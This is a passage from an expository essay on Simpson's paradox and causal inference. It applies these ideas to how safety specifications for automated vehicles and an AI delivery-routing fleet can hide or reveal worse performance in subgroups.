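Requiring an improvement for every group can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared deploying automated vehicles once they are slightly safer than human drivers, for instance by 10%, with waiting years until they are nearly perfect. They concluded that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. Waymo cites their study to argue against waiting for perfection, but says its own cars must also meet a separate safety standard before deployment.

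A rough calculation shows why the argument is strong. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If automated vehicles drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. A ten-year delay would therefore lead to about 4,000 more deaths. If Goodall's figures described a single year, a rule that blocked his vehicle for that year would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 more car occupants would die.

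Koopman and Widen reply that today's road users would bear a risk for the benefit of future ones, and that the benefits may never arrive. They also expect the public to reject vehicles that cause harm in a recognisable and avoidable pattern, whatever the total harm. Teoh and colleagues offer some evidence for this, describing two crashes that were enough to shut down entire programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian in another crash. Pedestrians are one of the groups that the extra condition is meant to protect.

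Such a backlash could reverse the calculation. Suppose waiting would produce vehicles that are 90% safer, which would prevent 3,600 deaths a year at the same share of miles. If early deployment prevented 4,000 deaths but provoked a ban that kept the better vehicles off the road for a little more than a year, it would save no lives on balance. Nobody knows how likely such a ban is. Public reactions can also be excessive, and the head of the US Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of a single viral video.

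The conflict is also less severe when engineers can fix the problem without withdrawing the whole fleet. If Goodall's vehicle hits pedestrians mainly at night, a company might keep it off the road after dark and preserve most of the benefit. A group condition leads to the most additional deaths when the only choices are to deploy everywhere or not at all.

### Disagreements about values and about statistics

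Better records could settle many of these disputes. If companies and governments recorded every vehicle's miles by street, hour and number of occupants, researchers could calculate how much safer Waymo is in San Francisco and whether its cars perform worse at dusk. They could also replace Goodall's estimate for Autopilot with a direct measurement.

No amount of data could determine whether saving 1,000 car occupants justifies killing 100 more pedestrians. Someone who wants to minimise deaths would accept that exchange, and someone who believes bystanders should not be put at greater risk to make other people safer would refuse it, even if they agreed on every number.

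The choice of baseline raises both a policy question about what society should expect of a machine and a practical question about what can be measured. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure the effect of replacing existing traffic. Streetsblog objects that this standard is far too low. Koopman and Widen treat the exclusion of drunk drivers as a policy decision, while Waymo notes that the mileage of sober drivers is hard to estimate.

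Small groups raise a similar difficulty. On the IIHS figures, Waymo would fail a rule that its crash rate must not exceed the human rate in any city, because its rate in Austin was 4% higher. It would pass a rule that forbade only statistically significant increases. The first rule can penalise companies for bad luck, and the second can leave people unprotected while their group is too small to provide clear evidence. Statisticians can estimate how often each rule would lead to these mistakes, but regulators have to decide which mistake is worse.

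## When the subgroups are right and when the average is

Waymo's comparison depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. A verdict on the delivery fleet needs a similar estimate. The company's records show that crashes per million miles rose from 2 to 3 on motorways and from 10 to 12 in the city, while total crashes fell from 600 to 390 because the motorways' share of the miles grew from 50% to 90%. But the verdict depends on where the vans would have driven without the AI system, which the records don't show.

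### Two explanations of one table

Suppose the system sets the delivery slots as well as the routes, so it is responsible for the hurried driving, and suppose it also moved the miles out of the city. Without it, the vans would have carried on as before and had 600 crashes. The system prevented 210 crashes, so the pooled verdict is right about the total. Motorway crashes rose from 100 to 270, which leaves other motorway users worse off, while city crashes fell from 500 to 120. People who live on city streets are much safer because four-fifths of the van traffic has gone, even though each remaining van mile is more dangerous.

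But suppose that a new motorway opened around the city that year, and the vans would have switched to it with or without the system. At the old crash rates, the new mix would have led to 280 crashes, so the system added 110 and the subgroup verdict is right. The system made both types of road more dangerous, and the total fell only because the new motorway took vans out of the city.

The truth could also lie in between, with the system moving some of the miles and the motorway moving the rest:

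| Motorway share without the system | Crashes without the system | Crashes with the system | Effect of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 390 | 210 fewer |
| 70% | 440 | 390 | 50 fewer |
| 76.25% | 390 | 390 | None |
| 90% | 280 | 390 | 110 more |

More detailed crash records wouldn't settle which row applies, because they would still describe only what happened. The records of a similar company that kept its human planners would help, and a trial would be better still. If the company randomly chose which vans the system routed, those vans would have about 3.9 crashes per million miles. The others would have about 6 if the system caused the shift in miles, or about 2.8 if the motorway caused it. This assumes that one group's routes don't affect the other group's crashes.

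### Confounders and mediators

The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses such cases with *causal graphs*. Each variable is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In both explanations of the fleet's table, an arrow runs from the AI system to crashes, because the system makes drivers hurry. The rest of the graph differs:

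- If the system moved the miles, the graph also contains AI system → type of road → crashes. The type of road is a *mediator*, a variable through which the action works.
- If the new motorway moved the miles, and its opening also prompted the company to buy the system, the graph contains AI system ← new motorway → type of road → crashes. The new motorway is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome.

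*Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu, 2023) gives a medical example of when to trust the subgroups and another of when to trust the average. Kidney stone size is a confounder if it influences both which treatment a patient gets and whether the treatment works. The better treatment for both small and large stones can then have the lower success rate overall (65% against 70% in Lu's example), and doctors should trust the subgroups. Blood pressure is a mediator for a drug that lowers it. Patients who take the drug may do worse than other patients with the same blood pressure, because of a side effect, yet do better overall because the drug moves many of them from the high-pressure group to the low-pressure group, so doctors should trust the overall result.

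Pearl's *back-door criterion* gives conditions under which an analyst can work out the effect of an action X on an outcome Y from ordinary records, by adjusting for a set of other variables Z. A back-door path is a route through the graph from X to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. The criterion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, has two conditions:

1. No variable in Z is an effect of X, whether direct or indirect.
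2. Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

If both hold, then:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summed over every value z of Z

The notation do(X) means that somebody intervenes to make X happen, rather than observing that it happened. The formula weights each subgroup by its share of the whole population, rather than its share of the cases in which X happened.

If the new motorway moved the miles, the type of road meets both conditions. Over the two years, 140 million of the 200 million miles, or 70%, were on motorways. The formula gives a rate of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.7 with the system and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 without it. The difference of 1.3 equals the rate part from Kitagawa's method. With the later year's mix, the rates are 3.9 and 2.8, which gives the 110 extra crashes. The back-door formula is therefore the same arithmetic as standardisation, and the graph determines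 whether the result measures an effect.

If the system shifted miles from one type of road to another, then road type is an effect of the system, and adjusting for it would break the first condition. No arrow points into the AI system, so there is also no back-door path to block, and the plain comparison of 3.9 with 6 is the right one.

Crash statistics can't show which graph is correct, because either graph could have produced them. *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference* (Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay, 2021) points out that Simpson used one set of numbers in two settings. His 52 cases were patients in one setting and playing cards in the other, from a pack that a baby had played with, leaving some cards dirty. The dirty cards had the same numbers as the men, the clean cards had the same numbers as the women, and red cards took the place of recoveries. Plain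 cards were red more often than court cards (kings, queens and jacks) among both the dirty cards and the clean ones, yet in the whole pack exactly half of each kind were red. The subgroups are the wrong guide here. If the baby preferred certain cards, dirtiness was an effect of a card's colour and rank, and sorting cards by a common effect of two properties can make those properties associated even when they are otherwise unrelated.

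An engineer who writes a world model for the fleet has to choose between the two graphs, because the model must predict the effects of actions. A verifier could correctly prove that the system will add 110 crashes a year if the model treats the mix as beyond the system's control, or that it will prevent 210 a year if the model lets routing change the mix.

### The causal sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the *sure-thing principle* in 1954, using the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy property before an election. If he would buy it knowing that one party had won, and would also buy it knowing that the other had, he should buy it without knowing the result. Colin Blyth argued in 1972 that Simpson's paradox is a counterexample. In each of two hospitals, treated patients may be more likely to recover than untreated ones, but a gambler who doesn't know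 a patient's hospital may do better to bet on an untreated patient recovering.

In 1982 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey changed Savage's story to show how the principle can fail for an action. Suppose buying the property makes a candidate the businessman dislikes more likely to win. He would buy after the election whatever the result, but he might sensibly refuse to buy before it. *The Sure Thing* likewise argues that the principle isn't a logical one, although people accept it almost immediately.

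*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) reassesses Savage's idea using modern causal reasoning. In Pearl's causal version, an action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, provided the action doesn't change the distribution of the subgroups.

To prove this, suppose first that nobody takes the action, and let *w*ₖ be subgroup *k*'s share of the population and *p*ₖ the probability of the event in that subgroup. Let *w′*ₖ and *p′*ₖ be the same quantities if somebody does take it. Every *p′*ₖ is greater than *p*ₖ.

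1. With the action, the overall probability is P′ = w′₁p′₁ + … + w′ₙp′ₙ.
2. The action doesn't change the shares, so w′ₖ = wₖ, and P′ = w₁p′₁ + … + wₙp′ₙ.
3. The shares are not negative and add up to 1, so putting the smaller pₖ in place of every p′ₖ lowers the sum. Hence P′ > w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, which is the overall probability without the action.

The argument also works for crash rates per mile. If the new motorway caused the shift in miles, the mix is 90% to 10% with or without the system, and the rate rises from 2.8 to 3.9, as the principle requires. If the system caused the shift, the second line of the proof fails because the mix without the system is 50% to 50%. The rate then falls from 6 to 3.9 even though both subgroup rates rise.

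Jeffrey's stricter proviso requires the choice of action to be statistically independent of the subgroups, which Pearl considers "overkill", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the new motorway shifted the miles onto motorways, most of the miles under the AI system are motorway miles, so the system and road type are associated and Jeffrey's version wouldn't apply. Pearl's version does, because the system didn't cause the association.

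A capable AI system often violates Pearl's proviso because it is useful partly for changing which situations arise, as the routing system does when it chooses roads. A system that can't do this directly can still change the mix of situations through other people's reactions, for instance if commuters start to avoid roads with many automated vehicles. A simple lane-keeping device would probably come closer to satisfying the proviso, since it doesn't control where the car goes.

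Whether the proviso holds depends on the partition, so the company can sometimes satisfy it by dividing the crashes differently. Suppose it sorts them by the van's delivery district. Customers decide how many parcels go to each district, and the routing system can't change that unless it chooses which orders to accept. If half of the parcels go to the old town and half to the suburbs in both years, crashes per parcel can't rise for both districts while the total falls from 600 to 390, though they could still rise for one.

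### Which partition counts

To prevent hidden deterioration, a company might write "no subgroup may get worse" into its specification. This rule fails unless the specification also names the subgroups, because somebody can almost always find a partition in which every subgroup got worse.

Suppose the fleet makes 10 million journeys in each year, and no journey involves more than one crash. Put every journey that ended in a crash into Part 1 and all the others into Part 2. The crash rate is now 100% in Part 1 and 0% in Part 2, in both years. Then move one safe journey from the earlier year into Part 1 and one crash from the later year into Part 2:

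| | Crashes before | Rate before | Crashes after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 600 of 601 journeys | 99.8% | 389 of 389 journeys | 100% |
| Part 2 | 0 of 9,999,399 | 0% | 1 of 9,999,611 | 0.00001% |
| All journeys | 600 of 10,000,000 | 0.006% | 390 of 10,000,000 | 0.0039% |

The fleet's crash rate fell by 35% overall but rose in both parts. The same construction works for any two-by-two table in which the better group has at least two failures and the worse group at least two successes, however far apart their rates are. A rule applied to every possible partition would therefore reject almost any fleet that had two crashes, even if it had a million before.

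This partition is useless because nobody could tell which part a journey belonged to until it was over. East Carolina University's *The Reversal Paradox (Simpson's Paradox)* recounts an example with a more sensible partition, given by the psychologists David Messick and J. P. van de Geer, who called such patterns a "reversal paradox" in 1981. Fires that more firefighters attend cause more damage, because larger fires bring out more firefighters. Among fires of the same size, more firefighters are associated with less damage. The size of a fire when the alarm goes off is a good basis for a partition because the firefighters haven't yet affected it.

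A specification can exclude absurd partitions by allowing only characteristics that are fixed before the system acts. Enough partitions would remain that some would probably show a reversal by chance, so the specification's writers need to name the subgroups in advance. Their choice is partly causal, because the system should not be able to move cases between subgroups. It is also partly a judgement about which groups deserve separate protection, such as pedestrians or people in the old town. If every person were a separate subgroup, the rule would forbid raising anybody's risk.

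The right partition can also depend on what people want to know. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Yet most departments showed no significant bias against women, and a few admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If an applicant's sex influenced the choice of department, the department was a mediator, and the overall rates were the right measure of the total difference in admission. But a dean who wanted to know whether admissions committees treated women unfairly had to compare applicants within each department, because the committees made their decisions there.

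In the fleet example, a safety inspector investigating the AI system's effect on driving would also want separate crash rates for motorways and city streets, even if the system prevented 210 crashes by shifting miles between them. Those rates show that the company could keep the new routes and relax the delivery slots.

### When subgroup rates mislead

Subgroup rates can also improve when the people in them are no better off. In 1985 the physician Alvan Feinstein and two colleagues compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later group at every stage. But doctors in 1977 had better scans, which found small secondary tumours that earlier doctors would have missed. Patients with such tumours were therefore classified as late-stage instead of early-stage. They were sicker than the other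 early-stage patients but healthier than the other late-stage patients, so reclassifying them raised the survival rate of both stages without changing anyone's outcome.

Feinstein named this the *Will Rogers phenomenon* after the American comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California had raised the average intelligence of both states. When he sorted the patients by their symptoms, which new scans couldn't alter, the two groups had similar survival rates.

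The fleet could improve its figures in the same way. Suppose that 10 million of its 90 million motorway miles are on slip roads and junctions, with 70 crashes, and the company decides to count them as city miles:

| | Miles before relabelling (millions) | Crashes before relabelling | Rate before relabelling | Miles after relabelling (millions) | Crashes after relabelling | Rate after relabelling |
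|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 90 | 270 | 3 | 80 | 200 | 2.5 |
| City streets | 10 | 120 | 12 | 20 | 190 | 9.5 |
| Whole fleet | 100 | 390 | 3.9 | 100 | 390 | 3.9 |

Both subgroup rates fall because the junctions' rate of 7 lies between the two groups' averages. If the specification capped the motorway rate at 2.6 and the city rate at 10, the fleet would have failed both caps before the relabelling and passed both afterwards. A company can prevent this by fixing the classification of every road before the system starts and by checking the pooled rate, which relabelling can't change.

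The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect in the opposite direction. Between 1992 and 2002, average scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test, fell among students at every level of high school grades, including A+ students (619 to 607) and C students (434 to 424), but the overall average rose from 501 to 516. The encyclopedia attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students at each level up to the next and so lowered the average of both the level they left and the one they joined.

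Standardisation would give the wrong answer here because it assumes that an A student in 2002 is comparable with an A student in 1992, and grade inflation breaks that assumption. At the 1992 mix of grades, the average would have fallen by about 8 points, which wrongly suggests that students got worse. The pooled average is more trustworthy in this case because it doesn't depend on the grades.

### Whether the paradox is causal

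Pearl thinks causal graphs explain both why reversals surprise people and what to do about them. On his account, people hear "treated patients recover more often" as "treating a patient makes recovery more likely". If the treatment can't change anybody's subgroup, the causal sure-thing principle makes a reversal of actual effects impossible, so a reversal in the recovery rates looks like a contradiction.

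The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick had reached similar practical conclusions in 1981 using a different idea, *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if, before learning their outcomes, one has no reason to expect any of them to turn out differently from the others. A doctor who knows a new patient's sex should compare the patient with earlier patients of that sex. Their second example uses the same numbers, but the treatments are two varieties of a plant, the subgroups are tall and short plants, and the outcome is a high or low yield. A farmer choosing between the varieties doesn't yet know how tall the plants will grow, so the farmer should compare them with all earlier plants of each variety.

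If the system kept choosing roads in the same way, the fleet's manager could treat next year's miles as exchangeable with this year's and use the pooled rate of 3.9 to predict the total. Estimating the system's effect is harder, because the manager must judge which earlier miles resemble those the vans would have driven without it, and that depends on why the vans moved. Lindley and Novick noted that causal reasoning would give the same answers in their examples.

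In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) doubt that Pearl's two graphs fit these examples. A patient's sex need not affect which treatment the patient receives, and a plant's genes may affect both its colour and its height. They assume instead that an unobserved common cause explains all of the association between the subgroups and the other two variables. If the common cause and all the other variables have only two possible values, adjusting for the cause always gives the same verdict as the subgroups. If the cause has three or more, either the subgroups or the total can be right. The two-value result helps an analyst who can't observe the cause, but it requires a strong assumption. If the unobserved cause for the vans were the kind of customer, there would probably be more than two kinds. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan agree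 with Pearl that the total is right when the action influences the subgroups.

The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reject the causal explanation of the surprise. They imagine two bags of marbles:

| | Red marbles in Bag 1 | Red marbles in Bag 2 | Red marbles in both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big marbles | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small marbles | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

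Big marbles can be more likely than small ones to be red in each bag, but less likely when the bags are mixed. People find this surprising even though nobody thinks size causes colour. When Bandyopadhyay and colleagues asked university students whether a pattern in two subgroups must carry over to the total, only 12% answered correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this shows people make the mistake but doesn't explain why.

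In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, Dong, Cai and Zhao accept the marble example as a genuine case but doubt that it matters much in practice. If marbles of each size were equally likely to go into either bag, such an uneven split would occur by chance less than once in a million times. If somebody sorted the marbles by size and colour, the sorting would be a cause, so the example would no longer be free of causation.

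The philosopher Branden Fitelson offers another explanation that doesn't rely on causes. "Treatment helps women" can mean that treated women recover more often than untreated women, which is true of Simpson's patients (44% against 40%). It can also mean that treated women recover more often than everyone else, which is false (44% against 56%). Reversals can't occur if one uses the second meaning throughout, and Fitelson suggests that people slip between the two. According to Lu, Fitelson concludes that one should accept the overall verdict. Lu objects that this ignores how difficult the cases were, as the kidney stone example shows.

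Much of this disagreement is about psychology and has little effect on how to write a safety specification. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give an example that refutes the claim that every reversal needs a causal explanation, but they agree that causation matters once somebody asks what to do about a reversal. Engineers deciding whether to deploy an AI system are asking that question.

The cases that Dong and colleagues add are more useful to engineers because they require causal reasoning but involve no confounder. One concerns total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented data, half of the patients with high total cholesterol have heart disease, and so do half of those with low total cholesterol. But the disease is more common with high total cholesterol both among patients with little HDL (61.5% against 57.1%) and among those with a lot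 of it (44.4% against 40%). HDL can't be a confounder because it is part of the total, not a cause of it. Dong and colleagues recommend replacing the total with its two parts as separate causes. The fleet's total miles have the same defect, since an extra million miles adds about 3 crashes on motorways and 12 in the city.

Another case involves measurements over time. If researchers recorded the heights of a class of American children and the mathematical knowledge of a class of Chinese children every year for six years, the two would be unrelated in any one year but strongly correlated over the whole period, because all the children grow and learn. Similarly, if a company plotted its AI system's share of the routes against its crash rate over six years, the two might be correlated only because the system spread while cars in general were getting safer.

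Chance can also produce reversals, especially in small samples. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that, as data accumulate, a reversal can appear, vanish and reappear in the opposite direction indefinitely. A company that used each month's figures to decide whether to trust the subgroups or the total could keep changing its mind. If it had first established whether the system was shifting miles between subgroups, it would at least know which figure to use.

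## Conditions on the data that exclude a reversal

If a company knows that its mix of miles across subgroups can't change, it doesn't have to choose between the subgroup rates and the pooled rate, because a rise in every subgroup's rate must also raise the pooled rate. Several weaker facts also exclude a reversal. The coarse model of total miles and total crashes contains none of them, so a verifier that uses it needs at least one more fact about the subgroups. An upper limit on the share of miles that the routing system can move is sometimes enough, even without a crash record for every road.

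The delivery fleet's crash rate rose from 2 to 3 per million miles on motorways and from 10 to 12 in the city, but its pooled rate fell from 6 to 3.9 because the motorways' share of the miles grew from 50% to 90%. Since this is a reversal, the fleet's data must violate any condition that excludes one, which makes the fleet a convenient test of proposed conditions.

### A fixed mix

Let *w*ₖ be subgroup *k*'s share of the miles, *r*ₖ its old rate and *r′*ₖ its new rate. If the shares are the same in both periods, then:

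R′ − R = w₁(r′₁ − r₁) + … + wₙ(r′ₙ − rₙ)

If the subgroup shares stay constant, the change in the pooled rate is a weighted average of the changes in the subgroups, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The causal sure-thing principle rests on this arithmetic. If the motorway share had stayed at 50%, the fleet's pooled rate would have risen by 1.5, which is between the rise of 2 in the city and the rise of 1 on motorways.

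To use this condition, a verifier needs to know only that the shares are equal, not the crash rates. The fleet can grow, provided the miles on each type of road grow by the same factor.

Lindley and Novick, in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981), and Mittal, in a 1991 paper on homogeneous subgroups, found a related result for two subgroups. A reversal can occur only if the subgroups are associated with both the policy and the outcome. In the fleet, motorway miles are more common under the AI system and less likely to involve a crash. If either association were missing, the pooled rate could not have hidden the deterioration.

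A shift in the mix of miles can hide worse driving only if it favours the safer roads. If the system had moved miles into the city while both rates rose, both changes would have raised the pooled rate. A verifier that knows the system never moves miles towards safer roads can therefore rule out a hidden deterioration without knowing how many miles it moves.

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay point out problems in Lindley and Novick's argument and gaps in Mittal's, and give a detailed proof. However, their theorem as printed has one of the directions wrong. It would require the subgroup that is more common under the new policy to have more crashes, and the fleet is a counterexample.

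A company can create a fixed mix by running a randomised trial. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call a comparison fair only if both pooled rates use the same weights, and point out that randomisation brings the weights close together in large samples, even for characteristics nobody has recorded. If the company randomly assigned vans to the AI system or to human planners, both groups would have similar drivers, vehicles and delivery districts. Their mixes of roads would differ, because the system chooses the roads after the assignment. Randomisation therefore excludes reversals only for partitions that the system can't influence.

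Even when the mix is exactly fixed, the rate in one subgroup can rise while the pooled rate falls. If the motorway rate fell from 2 to 1 and the city rate rose from 10 to 10.5, the pooled rate at the old mix would fall from 6 to 5.75. This isn't a reversal, because the motorway rate also fell.

### Rates that do not overlap

When nobody knows the mix, the subgroup rates can sometimes settle the matter by themselves. Suppose the lowest new rate is above the highest old rate. Then:

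1. R′ ≥ lowest new rate, because a pooled rate is never below the lowest subgroup rate.
2. R ≤ highest old rate, because a pooled rate is never above the highest subgroup rate.
3. The lowest new rate is above the highest old rate, so R′ > R, whatever the mix in either period.

The same argument works in the other direction if the highest new rate is below the lowest old rate. The verifier needs a bound on the subgroup rates in each period but does not need to know the mix of subgroups.

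The fleet fails this test. Its old rates run from 2 to 10 and its new ones from 3 to 12, so the ranges overlap almost completely. It would have passed only if the motorway rate had risen above 10. Most partitions that matter for safety will probably fail too, because people tend to single out subgroups whose risks differ greatly.

In Waymo's published figures, its highest rate of injury crashes in any city was 0.86 per million miles, in Los Angeles, and the lowest human benchmark was 1.95, in Phoenix. So no redistribution of miles among the five cities, by Waymo or by human drivers, could reverse the comparison. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would lower the Phoenix benchmark to about 1.3, still above 0.86. But this result holds only when the miles are split by city, and the rates might overlap if researchers could split them by time of day.

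Mittal also proved a converse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the ranges of the old and new subgroup rates overlap, some mix produces a reversal. Suppose every subgroup got worse, but the lowest new rate is below the highest old rate. The pooled rate still falls if almost all the old miles are in the subgroup with the highest old rate and almost all the new miles are in the subgroup with the lowest new rate. In the fleet, this happens if nearly every mile is at first in the city, at a rate of 10, and later on motorways, at a rate of 3.

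Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan show that a reversal with two subgroups also requires both rates of one subgroup to be below both rates of the other, as with 2 < 3 < 10 < 12. They are wrong to add that a subgroup's share must be above half in one period and below half in the other. If the motorway share had grown from 60% to 90%, the pooled rate would have fallen from 5.2 to 3.9 with both shares above half. A verifier that relied on their extra condition would have wrongly cleared the fleet.

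If *p* is the old motorway share and *q* the new one, the old pooled rate is 10 − 8*p* and the new one is 12 − 9*q*. The pooled rate falls exactly when *q* > (2 + 8*p*)/9. If the old share was 50%, the new share must exceed two-thirds. If at least 87.5% of the miles had already been on motorways, the old pooled rate would have been 3 or less, and no change in the mix could have lowered it despite the worse driving.

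### Conditions for two-by-two tables

Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list three things that must be true of any reversal in a pair of two-by-two tables. For the fleet, they are:

- The new rates on the two types of road differ.
- The old rates on the two types of road differ.
- The number of miles changed on at least one type of road.

The fleet meets all three conditions, and a reversal would be impossible if any of them were false. Suppose motorways and city streets both had a rate of 6 in the earlier year. The pooled rate that year would then be 6 whatever the mix, and if both rates rose, any weighted average of the new rates would be above 6. A verifier could therefore rule out a reversal by knowing only that the two rates were equal in one period. The condition on miles is much weaker than it could be, since doubling the miles on both types of road would satisfy it without changing the mix.

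Mittal's definition of homogeneous subgroups also includes a less obvious condition, based on growth instead of rates. For the fleet, it compares how much crashes grew with how much mileage grew. If the lowest growth in crashes on any type of road exceeds the highest growth in miles on any type, the pooled rate must have risen, because:

R′/R = (C′/C) ÷ (M′/M)

Total crashes grow by a factor *C′*/*C* that is at least the lowest growth factor for crashes on any type of road, and total miles grow by a factor *M′*/*M* that is at most the highest growth factor for miles on any type of road. Suppose motorway miles grew by 10% and city miles didn't change, while crashes grew by 20% on motorways and 15% in the city. Then the pooled crash rate must have risen by at least 1.15/1.10 − 1, or about 4.5%.

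A fixed mix is a special case of this condition. If miles grow by the same factor everywhere and every crash rate rises, crashes must grow by more than that factor everywhere. The actual fleet does not meet the condition because its city crashes fell to 0.24 times their earlier number while its motorway miles rose to 1.8 times their earlier total.

All these conditions guarantee the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose the two subgroups' rates rose from 1 and 2 to 3 and 4.5, increases of 2 and 2.5. The old and new ranges don't overlap. If the safer subgroup's share of the miles fell from 90% to 10%, the pooled rate would rise from 1.1 to 4.35. That increase of 3.25 has the right direction but overstates the deterioration in both subgroups.

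### What an unknown mix leaves open

Gong and Meng treat Simpson's paradox as a problem of incomplete models. An analyst may know every subgroup rate precisely and still have a model that is, in their words, "completely vacuous" about the subgroup weights. The pooled rate can then be anywhere between the lowest and highest subgroup rates.

The table gives the possible changes in the fleet's pooled rate when a verifier knows all four subgroup rates, for different amounts of information about the mix.

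| What the verifier knows about the mix | Old pooled rate | New pooled rate | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 to 10 | 3 to 12 | −7 to +10 |
| The old mix (50% motorways) | 6 | 3 to 12 | −3 to +6 |
| The old mix, and that the new motorway share is between 40% and 60% | 6 | 6.6 to 8.4 | +0.6 to +2.4 |
| The old mix, and that it hasn't changed | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |

Knowing the subgroup rates exactly isn't enough to determine whether the average will rise or fall if the mix is unknown, but it is enough if the mix shifts by at most 10 percentage points. Likewise, if a verifier knows only that the pooled rate will fall from 6 to 3.9, both types of road could become safer or both could become more dangerous.

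Gong and Meng also prove that a reversal is equivalent to what decision theorists call a *sure loss*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a manager relies on the pooled rate and would pay a small fee to have the AI system handle a journey of unknown type. Whether the journey turns out to use a motorway or city streets, the old driving has the better rate on that type of road, so the manager pays another fee to switch back. The manager has then paid twice and ended up with the original arrangement. The mistake is to weight the road types differently for the old driving and the new when both would have had to handle the same journey.

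Gong and Meng treat a reversal as sufficient but not necessary evidence that two pooled rates have different weights. If the motorway share had been 60%, the fleet would have shown no reversal, but the change in the mix would still have hidden more than half of the 1.5 rise at the old mix.

### A margin that allows for a changing mix

In practice, a mix is rarely fixed or completely unknown. A company may know that few of its miles can shift between roads, which limits how far a change in the mix alone can lower the pooled rate. If the rate falls by more than that, at least one subgroup must have improved.

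Let *d* be the *total variation distance* between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. It equals the share of all miles that would have to move between subgroups to turn one mix into the other. For the fleet, it is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Let *s* be the span of the new subgroup rates, the highest minus the lowest, which is 12 − 3 = 9. Writing Σ for the sum over all subgroups, the inequality has a short proof:

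1. R′ − R = Σ wₖ(r′ₖ − rₖ) + Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)r′ₖ. The first sum is the rate part at the old mix, and the second is the mix part at the new rates.
2. Some subgroups gain shares that add up to *d*, and others lose shares that add up to *d*. The gains multiply rates no lower than the lowest, and the losses multiply rates no higher than the highest, so the mix part is at least −*ds*.
3. If no subgroup improved, the rate part is zero or more. Hence R − R′ ≤ *ds*.

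A fall larger than *ds* therefore proves that some subgroup improved. For the fleet, *ds* is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so the actual fall of 2.1 does not prove this. The two parts are +1.5 and −3.6, so the mix part reaches its limit, as it always does when there are only two subgroups and miles move to the safer one.

The inequality still limits the hidden increase in the rates. The rate part can't exceed 3.6 − 2.1 = 1.5, so at the old mix the fleet's average rate would have been at most 7.5. In this case it would have been exactly 7.5.

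Splitting the change the other way, with the rate part at the new mix and the mix part at the old rates, gives the same inequality but with the span of the old rates. That span is 10 − 2 = 8, which gives a margin of 3.2. Both inequalities are valid, so a verifier can use the one with the smaller margin. The old rates are usually more convenient because a company can measure them before it deploys the system.

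A specification could therefore require the pooled rate to fall by more than *ds*, rather than just to fall. With at most 40% of miles moving and an old span of 8, the fleet's rate would have to drop below 2.8. The new mix would have produced a rate of 2.8 with no change in driving, so the system would have to improve on what rerouting alone could achieve.

A company can reduce the margin by limiting how many miles the system may move. If the limit were 10% of all miles, a pooled rate below 5.2 would prove that at least one type of road had become safer. But a tight limit also prevents much of the good the system could do. At the old rates, moving 40% of all miles to motorways cut the pooled rate by 3.2, while moving only 10% would cut it by 0.8.

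The margin also depends on the partition. Suppose the company splits the city into wide streets, with an old rate of 9.5, and the old town, with 12. The old span rises from 8 to 10, and the margin for the same shift rises from 3.2 to 4. A finer partition cannot reduce *d* or *s*, so a guarantee about many small subgroups needs a larger fall. But subgroups whose shares stay the same contribute nothing to the mix part, so a verifier can leave them out of the span. If the old town's share stayed the same, the relevant span would be 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 and the margin would be 3.

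If the verifier knows the shares but none of the subgroup rates, a bound based on ratios of shares still works. Let *q* be the smallest ratio of a subgroup's new share to its old one. If no subgroup improved, every term w′ₖr′ₖ is at least *q* times wₖrₖ, so R′ ≥ *q*R. The city's share fell from 50% to 10%, so *q* is 0.2, and the pooled rate would have to fall below 1.2 to prove that at least one subgroup improved. This threshold is much stricter than 2.8 because it allows for the possibility that motorways had no crashes.

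Epidemiologists have used similar reasoning for decades. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that a hidden trait could account for smokers' ninefold risk of lung cancer only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Gong and Meng describe such bounds as ways to exclude what are essentially Simpson's paradoxes.

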